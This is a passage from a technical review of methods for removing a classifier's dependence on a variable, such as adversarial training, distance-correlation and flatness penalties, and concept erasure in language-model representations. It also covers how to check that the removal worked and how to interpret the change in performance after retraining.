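The ordinary network's average score on background jets changed strongly with mass, while the adversarially trained network's score changed only slightly. Mass was still an input, so the small change does not mean that the adversarially trained network didn't use mass.

The penalty also removes only the variable that the experimenter supplies. Shimmin and colleagues trained another network against the logarithm of the mass divided by the jet's momentum. Its score stayed flat as that quantity changed, but selecting jets by the score distorted the mass spectrum much more than before.

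Ghosh and Nachman found something similar when *m* was the choice of simulation program. Two programs, Pythia and Herwig, model how quarks and gluons turn into jets in different ways. At a setting that kept 10% of W jets, an ordinary tagger's background rejection (the inverse of the share of background it accepts) differed by about 40% between the two. Adversarial training reduced this difference to about 20%, but hardly changed the difference between Pythia and a third program, Sherpa. The penalty had made the classifier less sensitive to the difference between Pythia and Herwig, but not to the modelling of jets in general.

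### Distance correlation

Training two networks is difficult, so Kasieczka and Shih looked for a measure of dependence that they could calculate directly from a batch. They chose distance correlation, a statistic from the 2000s, and named the resulting penalty DisCo. It measures whether pairs of examples that are far apart in *m* also tend to be far apart in score.

The calculation starts with the squared distance covariance:

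dCov²(m, s) = ⟨|m − m′| |s − s′|⟩ + ⟨|m − m′|⟩ ⟨|s − s′|⟩ − 2 ⟨|m − m′| |s − s″|⟩

Angle brackets denote averages. The plain, primed and double-primed symbols refer to three examples drawn independently from the data. The first term uses the same two examples for both distances. The last term uses the distance in *m* between one example and a second, and the distance in score between that same example and a third. If *m* and *s* are independent, all three averages equal the product of the two mean distances, and the terms cancel.

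The squared distance correlation divides this by the corresponding quantities for each variable alone:

dCorr²(m, s) = dCov²(m, s) / √[dCov²(m, m) × dCov²(s, s)]

dCorr² lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the variables are independent. Without the division, a classifier could reduce the penalty by shrinking its scores. Halving every score halves dCov²(m, s) but leaves dCorr² and the ranking of the examples unchanged.

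In the example where the score is *m*², there are nine equally likely pairs of values. The mean distance is 8/9 in *m* and 4/9 in score. The mean product of the two distances is also 4/9, because the pairs furthest apart in *m* (−1 and 1) have the same score.

For the last term, we need the mean distance from each value to a random example. In *m*, these are 1, 2/3 and 1 for the values −1, 0 and 1. In score, they are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The average of their products is 10/27. Therefore:

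dCov²(m, s) = 4/9 + (8/9 × 4/9) − 2 × 10/27 = 8/81

The same calculation gives 40/81 for *m* with itself and 16/81 for the score with itself. The squared distance correlation is (8/81) / √(40/81 × 16/81) = 0.316. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0, so a penalty on it would not push the classifier to change this score, but DisCo's penalty would.

Kasieczka and Shih add λ dCorr², calculated on the background jets in each batch, to the classification loss. This trains one network to minimise one quantity. The penalty cannot fall below zero, so the classifier cannot reduce its loss without limit, as it could by outpacing an adversary. In their tests, DisCo performed about as well as adversarial training and needed only one extra setting, λ.

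The penalty's main drawback is the memory it needs. A batch of 2,048 examples, the size that Kasieczka and Shih used, requires a table of about 4.2 million distances for each variable if the penalty covers every example. *Elaborating Higgs to dimuon decay from gluon fusion* (2024) reduces this burden by calculating the penalty on a random 1% of each batch, and only on every second pass through the data. The simple estimate of distance covariance has a bias that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so it is less accurate on small samples. Kasieczka and Shih found that correcting the bias made no practical difference with their large batches.

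### Flatness and moment penalties

A flatness penalty compares the score distribution in each bin of *m* with the distribution over all bins. Ghosh and Nachman give it as:

D = Σ b_m ∫ |F_m(s) − F(s)|² ds

Here b_m is the share of examples in bin *m*, F_m(s) is the share of that bin's examples with a score of s or less, and F(s) is that share among all examples. In the example with *m*², a third of all scores are 0, so F(s) is 1/3 for s between 0 and 1. Over the same range, F_m(s) is 1 for the bin where *m* is 0, and 0 for the other two bins. The penalty is (1/3) × (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 0.22, so it also detects the dependence.

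Moment decomposition, or MoDe, extends this idea by allowing a chosen form of dependence. At each score, it fits a polynomial to F_m as a function of *m* and penalises only the part the polynomial doesn't fit. An order-zero polynomial is a constant, so it allows no dependence and gives a flatness penalty. Order one allows a straight line, and order two allows a parabola.

In *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) explain why physicists might want this. LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, uses neural networks to decide which collisions to record. The networks look for particles that contain a bottom quark. These particles travel about a centimetre before they decay. The networks should reject candidates with very short lifetimes, because most of these are background, but treat all long lifetimes alike. Albrecht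 and colleagues therefore chose order two and required the output's dependence on lifetime to run in one direction only.

This flexibility makes MoDe unsuitable for a removal test unless the order is zero. Without the requirement about direction, a penalty of order two would be zero for the score *m*², because a parabola fits its dependence on *m* exactly.

### Which examples must satisfy independence

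An experimenter can require the classifier's output to be independent of the variable over all examples, within each class, or within one class only. This choice can affect the result more than the choice between an adversary and DisCo.

Suppose half the examples are positive, half have high *m*, and *m* agrees with the label 80% of the time. Then 80% of high-*m* examples are positive, but only 20% of low-*m* examples are. A yes/no output that is independent of *m* over all examples must be yes for the same share q of each group.

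In the high-*m* group, the share of yes outputs is q and the share of positives is 0.8, so the error rate is at least |0.8 − q|. In the low-*m* group, it is at least |q − 0.2|. These two bounds add up to at least 0.6 for any q. The groups are the same size, so the overall error rate is at least 0.3 and the accuracy is at most 70%.

This limit applies to every classifier, including a perfect one that never uses *m*. Such a classifier has to lose at least 30 points of accuracy, so the drop isn't evidence that it relied on *m*. The loss grows the more closely *m* follows the label. If they agree in a share *a* of the examples, where *a* is at least one half, the limit is 1.5 − *a*. At 95% agreement, the limit is 55%.

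The classifier needs information about *m* even to reach 70%. With q at 0.5, it has to reject three eighths of the positives at high *m*, accept three eighths of the negatives at low *m*, and make no other errors, which it can do only if it can tell high *m* from low *m*. If it could work out only the label from the inputs, it would have to accept positives and negatives at the same rate to equalise the two groups, which gives an accuracy of 50%.

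A perfect classifier satisfies independence within each class, because it outputs yes for every positive and no for every negative, whatever the value of *m*. So does any classifier whose error rate within each class is the same at every value of *m*. This condition is usually better for a removal test because it does not penalise a classifier merely for being accurate when *m* is correlated with the label.

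One way to make the score independent of *m* within each class is to calculate a separate penalty for each class. Another is to give the adversary the true label as well as the score, as Ghosh and Nachman do, so that it can learn a different rule for each class. The adversary can already use the label to predict *m*, so the score helps it only if the score depends on *m* within a class.

Physicists often require the classifier's output to be independent of the variable on the background alone, as in W tagging. *Preserving physically important variables in optimal event selections* (2019) applies this requirement to the mass of a pair of bottom-quark jets. A removal test needs more than this. Suppose a classifier gives all background jets a score of 0, and gives signal jets a score of 1 only if their mass is close to 80 GeV. Its output is independent of mass on the background, but it still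 accepts or rejects signal jets by their mass.

Restricting the penalty to one class can also cause trouble in training. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation*, trained a network to produce two independent scores. When the distance correlation penalty covered only the background, almost all background events scored below 0.5. The two scores were still clearly correlated among the few events that scored higher, but these events were too few to affect the penalty much. Applying the penalty to both classes avoided this.

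### Choosing the penalty strength

The value of λ means little outside a given set-up. Kasieczka and Shih scanned values up to 600 with the squared distance correlation, while Albrecht and colleagues chose 0.8 with the unsquared version. Part of the difference comes from the square. When the distance correlation is 0.01, a small reduction in it lowers the squared penalty by only a fiftieth as much as the unsquared one. Experimenters therefore train a series of classifiers with different values of λ and compare them. Including λ = 0, as Ghosh and Nachman did, is useful for checking that the new training set-up alone does not change the classifier's performance.

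The best λ depends on the purpose. Louppe and colleagues ran a test on W tagging in which *m* indicated whether dozens of other proton collisions had overlapped with the one of interest. Their measure of discovery significance peaked at about 7 without the penalty and 7.8 with λ = 10. A λ of 500 gave a lower peak because the classifier had lost too much accuracy.

The scan by Hawthorne-Gonzalvez and Sevior shows that choosing λ by linear correlation can be misleading. Their variable was ΔE, the difference between a B meson's measured and expected energies. Signal events cluster near zero, while background events spread over a wide range. ΔE was not one of the classifier's 19 inputs, but some of them were strongly correlated with it, and the ordinary network gave higher scores to background events near zero. Selecting events by score therefore made the background peak where the signal should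 be.

The table shows the percentage of background events that each network rejected when it kept 92.5% of the signal. The last column is the linear correlation between score and ΔE for background events.

| λ | Rejected, full range | Rejected, near ΔE = 0 | Difference | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 81.3 | 63.2 | 18.1 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 79.7 | 66.6 | 13.1 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 10.7 | 0.012 |
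| 1.5 | 74.6 | 67.4 | 7.2 | −0.024 |
| 2 | 70.2 | 66.6 | 3.6 | −0.057 |
| 3 | 64.3 | 63.0 | 1.3 | −0.106 |
| 5 | 51.9 | 53.4 | −1.5 | −0.175 |

If the score were independent of ΔE, the network would reject the same share of background everywhere, and the difference would be zero. At λ = 1, the linear correlation has almost disappeared, but the difference is still 10.7 points. As λ rises to 3, the difference shrinks to 1.3 points while the correlation strengthens to −0.106. Hawthorne-Gonzalvez and Sevior also found that the shape of the spectrum became steadily less distorted as λ increased.

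The two measures can move in opposite directions because they are sensitive to different patterns. Linear correlation measures whether scores tend to rise or fall across the ΔE range, so a bump in the middle can contribute almost nothing to it, as in the example with *m*². Neither measure is enough to establish independence. At λ = 3, the correlation shows that the score still depends on ΔE, even though the difference in rejection is small.

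Hawthorne-Gonzalvez and Sevior attribute the negative correlations to the adversary, which at large λ dominates before the classifier has had enough updates to respond. The choice of examples may also have contributed, because their adversary appears to have processed signal as well as background. If so, the penalty required independence over both classes together, and this caused some of the loss in rejection. They chose λ = 1.5 as the best compromise for their measurement.

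A scan over λ can also skip some of the best compromises. Suppose only three classifiers are possible:

| | Classification loss | Dependence D |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Classifier B | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Classifier C | 0.60 | 0 |

A has the lowest total loss when λ is below 0.8, and C has the lowest when λ is above 0.8. B never has the lowest, because its total loss is lower than A's only when λ is above 1.25 and lower than C's only when λ is below 0.5. Someone trying a range of λ values would see a sudden jump from A to C, and might conclude that nothing lies between them.

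The CMS Collaboration describes how to avoid this problem by setting an upper limit on D and minimising the classification loss within that limit. With a limit of 0.3, the best choice is B. During training, the software strengthens the penalty while D is above the limit and weakens it while D is below. An extra term damps the oscillations that this would otherwise cause. In the Collaboration's case, the trade-off was mostly smooth enough for an ordinary scan, and the two approaches gave similar final performance. But the version with limits needed about 10 training runs to find a good classifier, compared with about 1,000 for the search over λ.

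### What physics experiments use now

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use distance correlation, often limiting its value instead of using a fixed λ. *Search for resonant production of lepton-enriched semivisible jets in proton-proton collisions* (2026) trains a network that outputs two scores. It limits three distance correlations, one between the scores and one between each score and the transverse mass, the variable in which the search looks for a new particle.

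At LHCb, Albrecht and colleagues tried DisCo and MoDe and preferred MoDe. For candidates built from three particle tracks, the share of true signal that the ordinary network accepted fell by about 2.2 percentage points for each extra picosecond of lifetime. With MoDe, it fell by 0.7 ± 0.6 points. Lifetime was not an input to these networks, but they could estimate it from how far the tracks passed from the original collision.

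Other recent work avoids penalties. CMS used an adversary to reduce an older tagger's dependence on jet mass, but trained its successor, the Higgs tagger in *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons*, without one. Instead, CMS varies the mass of the simulated signal, as described earlier, and samples each class evenly in mass and momentum. Selecting jets with the new tagger distorts the background mass spectrum less than the older one did. The new tagger also has a different design and more than four times as many parameters, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

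Some experimenters drop inputs that are correlated with the variable they want to remove. *Study of B⁺ → μ⁺ν_μ decays at Belle and Belle II* (2026) removes any input whose correlation with the muon's momentum exceeds 10%. This is easy and needs no tuning, but if the 10% refers to linear correlation, an input with a strong non-linear dependence could stay in. Inputs that are each weakly correlated with the momentum could also determine it together.

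## Checking that the variable has been removed

Two ways of removing the same variable from the same classifier can lower its performance by very different amounts. Planing the jet mass lowered the AUC of Bradshaw and colleagues' network from 0.872 to 0.778, while rescaling the inputs to make them less dependent on mass lowered it only to 0.829. These drops can't both measure how much the original network relied on mass, because the drop from planing is more than twice as large. The rescaled network's score also depended more on mass than the planed network's did. At the same signal efficiency (the share of signal that passes), the rescaled network distorted the background mass spectrum nearly twice as much.

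An experimenter can't interpret a drop in performance without knowing how much the new classifier still depends on the variable. If performance doesn't drop, the original classifier may never have needed the variable, or the removal may have failed, so that the new classifier still uses it.

### Checking the score

If the score is independent of *m* among background examples, those that pass a cut (score above some threshold) have the same distribution of *m* as all background examples. Any difference between the two distributions beyond chance fluctuations is a sign that the score still depends on *m*.

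A common measure of this difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Let p_i be the share of background examples in bin i of *m* before the cut, q_i the share after it, and a_i the average of the two. Then:

JSD = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / a_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / a_i)

The JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose half of the background jets are heavier than 100 GeV before the cut, and three quarters of the remaining ones are heavier than 100 GeV after it. With one bin below 100 GeV and one above, the JSD is 0.049.

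Physicists often report the inverse of the JSD, here about 20, so that a higher number means less dependence. Kasieczka and Shih show that the cut changes the mass spectrum very little for a network with an inverse JSD of about 1,000. In the two-bin example, an inverse JSD of 1,000 would mean that the share of heavy jets rose from 50% to only about 54%.

The result depends on where the experimenter places the cut. A very loose cut accepts nearly everything, so it hardly changes the distribution of *m* even if the score depends strongly on *m*. Kasieczka and Shih use the cut that keeps 50% of the signal.

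Comparing classifiers at the same signal efficiency still favours weak ones, which reject less background and so tend to distort it less. Bradshaw and colleagues saw this with jets that have three or four prongs. A single hand-built variable distorted the background less than an ordinary network did at the same signal efficiency, but about as much at the same background rejection. A retrained classifier can therefore appear more independent of *m* just because it has become worse. Comparing classifiers at equal background rejection guards against this.

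Random fluctuations in the histograms also raise the JSD. With 50 mass bins and 1,000 background jets above the cut, a score independent of mass would still give a JSD of roughly 0.009 on average, or a 1/JSD of about 110. About 90,000 jets would have to pass the cut to bring the average JSD down to 0.0001. Kasieczka and Shih, who used 50 bins, set aside 770,000 background jets for testing to keep this error small. An experimenter can estimate the noise by shuffling the scores among the background examples and recalculating the JSD.

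Independence requires the distribution of *m* to stay the same at every threshold, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison at several thresholds, for the signal as well as the background.

### Two comparisons of removal methods

In 2018 the ATLAS Collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider compared several ways of making a W tagger independent of jet mass. Kasieczka and Shih repeated the study with their own simulated jets and added planing and DisCo. For each classifier they plotted the inverse JSD against the background rejection, both at 50% signal efficiency.

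The plot showed a clear trade-off between rejecting background and removing dependence on mass. DisCo and adversarial training performed about equally well, and both did better than simpler methods such as correcting a single hand-built variable for its typical value at each mass. The planed network fell on DisCo's trade-off curve, meaning that it rejected about as much background as a DisCo network whose score had the same remaining dependence on mass. This suggests that the planed network lost rejection because that much dependence had been removed, not because of the particular way planing removes it. With a larger λ, DisCo could also remove some of the dependence that planing left.

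Kasieczka and Shih also tested a more powerful network that took each jet as a 40-by-40 image. DisCo worked equally well on this network, even though the added power might have let it overcome the penalty. At the strictest levels of independence, the image network classified jets about as well as the network that used hand-built variables.

Bradshaw and colleagues compared a similar set of methods on their two-pronged jets. Their rescaling method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds combinations of the inputs that are not linearly correlated with one another. Within each range of jet mass, the method transforms the inputs so that those of background jets have the same averages and spreads and no linear correlations. The network receives the transformed inputs in both training and use. Other differences between mass ranges can survive, which may be why the method removed less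 dependence than planing.

| Method | AUC without removal | AUC with removal | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA rescaling, network | 0.872 | 0.829 | 421 |
| Adversary, network | 0.872 | 0.807 | 49,429 |
| uBoost, decision trees | 0.863 | 0.783 | 1,495 |
| Planing, network | 0.872 | 0.778 | 406 |
| Linear correction, single variable | 0.747 | 0.687 | – |

The planed network took about seven minutes to train, no longer than an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network took nearly 14 hours, more than 100 times as long, even though it ran on graphics processors. But among classifiers that rejected more than about nine tenths of the background, the adversarially trained network distorted the mass spectrum least, followed by the planed network. For three- and four-pronged jets, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

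Bradshaw and colleagues measured the distortion mainly with the Bhattacharyya distance, which also runs from 0 to 1 and gave similar results to the square root of the JSD. In the example where the share of heavy jets rises from 50% to 75%, the distance is 0.18. For several of the decorrelated classifiers, it rose from about 0.1 when they let through a tenth of the background to about 0.25 when they let through a hundredth, so they appeared much less independent of mass at the tighter cut. Chance accounts for some of the increase, because a hundredth of the background in the test set was only about 230 jets.

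### Why an adversary at chance is not enough

Researchers who work with text usually remove the variable from an internal representation instead of from the score. The representation is a list of numbers that the network's earlier layers, called the encoder, compute from the input and the later layers turn into a score. It can contain hundreds of numbers, too many to check with histograms, so researchers usually check the removal by training a probe to predict *m* from the representation.

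During training, an adversary already tries to predict the variable, but its accuracy is not a reliable check that the variable has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this early and clearly in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network on about 166,000 tweets to predict whether the sentiment was positive or negative. They wanted to remove the writer's race, using labels that an earlier project had inferred from the writer's location and choice of words. They balanced the data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy for both sentiment and race.

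After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, so the removal seemed complete. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary, on the same data. It reached 56.0%. On tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, a new probe reached 59.7%.

The same pattern appeared for other variables and for another task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The table shows accuracies in per cent. The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every row.

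| Main task | Variable | Fresh probe, no adversary | Fresh probe, with adversary | Main task, no adversary | Main task, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

For gender, adversarial training lowered the fresh probe's accuracy by only 1.6 points. Someone who relied on the adversary would have concluded that the network could perform the task almost as well without gender, even though most of the recoverable information about gender was still there.

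The fresh probe probably did better because it could train as long as it needed on a fixed representation, while the adversary had to keep up with a changing encoder. The encoder had not removed the variable even from its own training tweets. When Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, the probes still reached between 58.1% and 64.3%.

Making the adversary stronger helped only in some cases. For sentiment and race, enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 gave no improvement. Tripling λ raised the fresh probe's accuracy to 60.2%, and with λ at 5 the network could no longer learn the main task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network again failed to learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that experimenters should always verify the removal with a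 separately trained probe, preferably on unseen data.

They also traced some of the remaining information to its source. When they combined parts of a network that revealed race with parts of one that mostly did not, the layer that processes the words in order contributed more to revealing race than the stored representations of individual words did. Rare words also seemed to contribute, possibly because training had adjusted their representations too few times. The tweets for which the probes consistently predicted the writer's race contained rarer words than other tweets did.

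### How far erasure has come, and what it costs

Concept erasure methods transform the representations of an already trained language model so that a variable becomes hard to recover. Some linear methods provably prevent any linear probe from recovering the variable, but a nonlinear probe often still can. Newer methods are designed to block nonlinear probes as well.

A common test uses about 400,000 online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The language model BERT turns each biography into 768 numbers. The aim is to erase gender from these numbers while keeping the profession predictable from them.

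In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) discard directions in the representation until the distributions for men and women look alike. Their method, LEOPARD, lets the experimenter choose how many dimensions to keep. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy of probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
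| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Going from 150 dimensions to 50 made gender only slightly harder to predict, but reduced profession accuracy by more than 11 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger also report the minimum description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to predict the variable. The ranking of erasure methods can depend on which measure is used. Probes predicted gender more accurately after two older methods, FaRM and KRaM, than after LEOPARD, but the older methods hid gender better by minimum description length.

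The result can also depend on the probe. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train several kinds of nonlinear probe and report the most accurate. On the same biographies and type of BERT representation that Saillenfest and Lemberger used, the best probe's accuracy stayed more than 8 points above chance for every earlier erasure method they tested. One of those methods was KRaM, for which Saillenfest and Lemberger had measured accuracy only about 3 points above chance. The two groups used different code and different probes, and either could explain the gap.

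Their own method, Obliviator, brought the probes' accuracy close to chance. It works in rounds. Each round trains an encoder to reduce a measure of nonlinear dependence between its output and the variable, then rearranges that output to make other information easier to use. Like distance correlation, the measure is zero only when the two are independent, provided the experimenter chooses a suitable version of it.

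*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) introduced a method that loses much less of the other information in the representation. It trains an encoder with the same kind of dependence penalty, together with a decoder that must reconstruct the original representation from the encoder's output and the person's true gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, gender is the only information the encoder can drop without making the reconstruction worse.

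When the gender probe's accuracy was about 56%, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same probe accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% if it used the profession labels during erasure. Both methods had hidden gender equally well from the probe, so the 18-point gap between 74% and 56% cannot be due to the role of gender in predicting professions. Much of the loss under Obliviator must have come from erasing other information. An experimenter who had used only Obliviator could easily have mistaken this loss for evidence that the profession classifier relied on gender.

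The loss in profession accuracy also varies with the language model. With representations from DeepSeek, Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at about 76% while the gender probe's accuracy was about 57%. With LLaMA they kept about 81%, but the probe still reached about 63%, so the removal was incomplete. They prove that erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and both the erased representation and the information worth keeping are fully independent of the variable. Training on a finite sample does not guarantee any of these conditions, so the result still has to be checked with fresh probes.

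### What a failed probe leaves open

Even a newly trained probe can miss information if it is too simple. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows this in a network small enough to trace completely. The encoder compresses 16 input features, each present in a tenth of the examples, into four numbers, and the output layer is trained to reconstruct all 16. After this ordinary training, Samanta and colleagues trained the network to stop outputting one feature, called B.

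At first they kept the encoder fixed and trained only the output layer. The AUC of the output for B fell from 0.853 to 0.504. But resetting only the constant that the network adds to that output brought the AUC back to 0.820, so the four numbers still contained the information about B.

They then repeated the experiment, this time letting the encoder change too. B's contribution to the four numbers shrank to about a hundredth of its original size. The table gives the average AUC of two probes used to detect B from the four numbers. One was linear, and the other combined many small decision trees.

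| Probe | Encoder fixed | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Decision trees | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Decision trees, with noise added to the four numbers | 0.915 | 0.502 |

The linear probe could no longer detect the feature. The trees still could, but a small amount of random noise was enough to prevent this, so the remaining information was faint. Samanta and colleagues conclude that a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. They do not claim that large language models behave like their small network.

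At least one of the probes should be nonlinear, even if the rest of the classifier is linear. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 whenever *m* is low, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability when *m* is high. A linear probe that uses this number has an AUC of 0.5. But if the classifier's last layer passes the number on as the score, *m* can be determined exactly from the score.

### What accuracy to expect from a probe

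A probe accuracy of 50% is the right target only if the label gives no information about *m*. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their tweets to meet this condition, but in most data sets the label and *m* are correlated.

In the earlier example where *m* agrees with the label 80% of the time, a perfect classifier's output predicts *m* with 80% accuracy even if the classifier never uses *m*. Forcing the probe's accuracy down to 50% would limit the classifier's accuracy to 70%.

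The probe accuracy to expect also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier is right 90% of the time in each class and at each value of *m*, its output agrees with *m* in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. If it is right 75% of the time, its output agrees with *m* in 65% of cases. So a removal method that only lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 75% would lower the probe's accuracy from 74% to 65%. This would look like partial removal, even though the classifier's output did not depend on *m* within a class before or after the change.

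The solution is to run the probe within each class. Accuracy is still a poor measure, because 80% of the positives have high *m*, so a probe that always guesses "high" is right 80% of the time on them. AUC avoids this problem because it does not depend on how common each value of *m* is.

Another option is to balance the probe's data so that every combination of label and *m* is equally common. Elazar and Goldberg did this when they trained the encoder on skewed tweets, with 80% of one sentiment from one racial group and 80% of the other sentiment from the other group. A probe could have predicted race fairly well on data with that skew just by predicting sentiment. On balanced data, predicting sentiment would give only 50% accuracy, but the probe reached 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one.

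A probe run on balanced data can miss dependence on *m* that runs in opposite directions in the two classes. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of high-*m* examples and 70% of low-*m* examples, in both classes. In balanced data it outputs "yes" for half of the high-*m* examples (90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives) and for half of the low-*m* examples (70% and 30%). A probe given only the output therefore predicts *m* no better than chance. Among the positives alone, however, "yes" is more common when *m* is high. Giving the probe the true label along with the output would also reveal the dependence.

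In the biographies, professions differ in their share of women, so even a perfect profession classifier's output would predict gender with more than 53.5% accuracy. Debiasing until a probe's accuracy falls to that level therefore also removes some information about profession. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that strong debiasing inevitably reduces accuracy when the variable and the label are highly correlated. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing race from tweets hurt performance more as they increased its correlation with sentiment. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence, but some of the loss would remain even with a perfect estimate.

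### A checklist

1. Run every check on the original classifier too, to see how much dependence there was to remove.
2. Use examples that played no part in the removal.
3. For a score, compare the distribution of *m* before and after several cuts, within each class. Shuffle the scores and repeat to see how much difference chance alone produces.
4. For a representation, freeze the encoder and train several fresh probes, at least one of them nonlinear. Report the most accurate, and ignore the adversary's own accuracy.
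5. Judge the probes by their AUC within each class.
6. Compare drops in performance only between classifiers with similar amounts of remaining dependence.

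## Reading the change in performance after retraining

Once the checks show that a retrained classifier no longer depends on the variable, the experimenter can compare its performance with the original classifier's. An invented example with two variables shows how much the experimenter can conclude from this comparison.

Half the examples are positive. The variables *m* and *z* are each high for 80% of positives and low for 80% of negatives, and they are independent within each class. A classifier that uses only one of them has an AUC of 0.80.

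The best score uses both variables. The likelihood ratio is 16 when both are high, 1 when they disagree and 1/16 when both are low. These cases make up 64%, 32% and 4% of the positives, and 4%, 32% and 64% of the negatives. A random positive scores higher than a random negative with probability 0.64 × 0.96 + 0.32 × 0.64 = 0.819 and ties with probability 0.154. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.819 + 0.154/2 = 0.896.

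Planing *m* leaves *z* as informative as before, because the two are independent within each class. A classifier retrained on the planed data learns to use *z* alone and reaches an AUC of 0.80. Deleting *m* and retraining gives the same result.

### What each outcome supports

If the experimenter planes both variables, the AUC falls to 0.50. A fall to chance shows that the planed variables carry all the information about the label that this kind of network could find, as the mass did for the vector Z′. A linear network can miss differences that a deep one would find. Since the retrained network found nothing else useful, the original classifier must have relied on the planed variables or on proxies for them, but the result doesn't show which.

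A partial drop is harder to interpret. Suppose one classifier ranks examples by *m* and breaks ties by *z*, while another ranks them by *z* and breaks ties by *m*. Both have the best possible AUC of 0.896, because examples with high *m* and low *z* are equally common in the two classes, as are those with low *m* and high *z*. If each classifier accepts half the examples, the first accepts exactly those with high *m*, and the second accepts exactly those with high *z*.

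Retraining without *m* gives an AUC of 0.80, a drop of 0.096, whichever classifier the experimenter started with. Scrambling *m* in the original classifier's inputs distinguishes the two, because it lowers the AUC to 0.65 for the *m*-first classifier but only to 0.80 for the *z*-first one.

A drop in performance after deleting *m* can show that the original classifier used *m*. If no classifier can exceed an AUC of 0.80 without *m*, a classifier with an AUC of 0.896 must use *m* at least a little. This argument holds only if the retrained classifier is close to the best possible without *m*, since a poorly trained replacement would make any original appear to depend on *m*. The argument also fails for planing, which removes information from other inputs correlated with *m*, because the original may have used only those inputs.

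Performance can also stay the same even when the original classifier relied on the removed variable. Suppose the original uses only *m*, perhaps because its training stopped too early, and has an AUC of 0.80. The classifier retrained without *m* uses *z* instead and also has an AUC of 0.80. An experimenter who checked the baseline would have noticed that 0.80 is well below the possible 0.896, but this check doesn't help when the two variables carry the same information.

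### Redundancy and the order of removal

If *z* is an exact copy of *m*, the best possible AUC is 0.80. Deleting *m* and retraining leaves it at 0.80, while planing *m* lowers it to 0.50. Neither result depends on which column the original classifier used.

When an experimenter removes variables one after another, the importance attributed to each depends on the order of removal. The table shows the drop in AUC at each step.

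| | First variable removed | Second variable removed |
|---|---|---|
| *m* and *z* independent within each class, deleted or planed | 0.096 | 0.300 |
| *z* a copy of *m*, deleted | 0 | 0.300 |
| *z* a copy of *m*, planed | 0.300 | 0 |

In every row *m* and *z* are interchangeable, so the difference in credit comes only from the order of removal. Deletion gives more credit to the variable removed last, because nothing is left to replace it. When a variable has a copy, planing gives more credit to whichever is planed first, because planing it also removes the copy's information. Deletion has a different effect on variables that are useful only together, such as the two coins whose product is the label, because deleting either coin removes all the information about the label.

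In the left-handed Z′ case, Chang and colleagues planed the mass before the rapidity variable. The opposite order could have produced different drops in performance, so the sizes of the two drops are not each variable's share of the original network's reliance.

Statisticians call the deletion test leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO (*xplainfi*, 2026). *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that LOCO can rate a variable as relatively unimportant even if the original model used it heavily, because the retrained model can use proxies instead.

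*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a simulated case with five inputs. The outcome depends on X4, X5 and their product. X3 has no effect of its own, but X4 is a slightly noisy copy of it. Scrambling inputs without retraining showed that both X4 and X5 were important to the trained models. LOCO, which retrains the model without the input being tested, singled out X5. Given the size of the noise, deleting X4 should raise the squared error by only about 0.02, compared with about 2 for X5, because a retrained model can use X3 instead of X4.

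One remedy is to delete variables in groups as well as one at a time. *iLOCO* (2025) adds the drops in performance from deleting each of two variables and subtracts the drop from deleting both. For *m* and its exact copy, the drops in AUC give 0 + 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. A strongly negative value marks a pair as important but correlated. A positive value indicates that the variables work together, as with the two coins, which give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A negative value doesn't show that the two variables are copies, however, because the measure is also negative (−0.204) for the original *m* and *z*, which are independent within each class.

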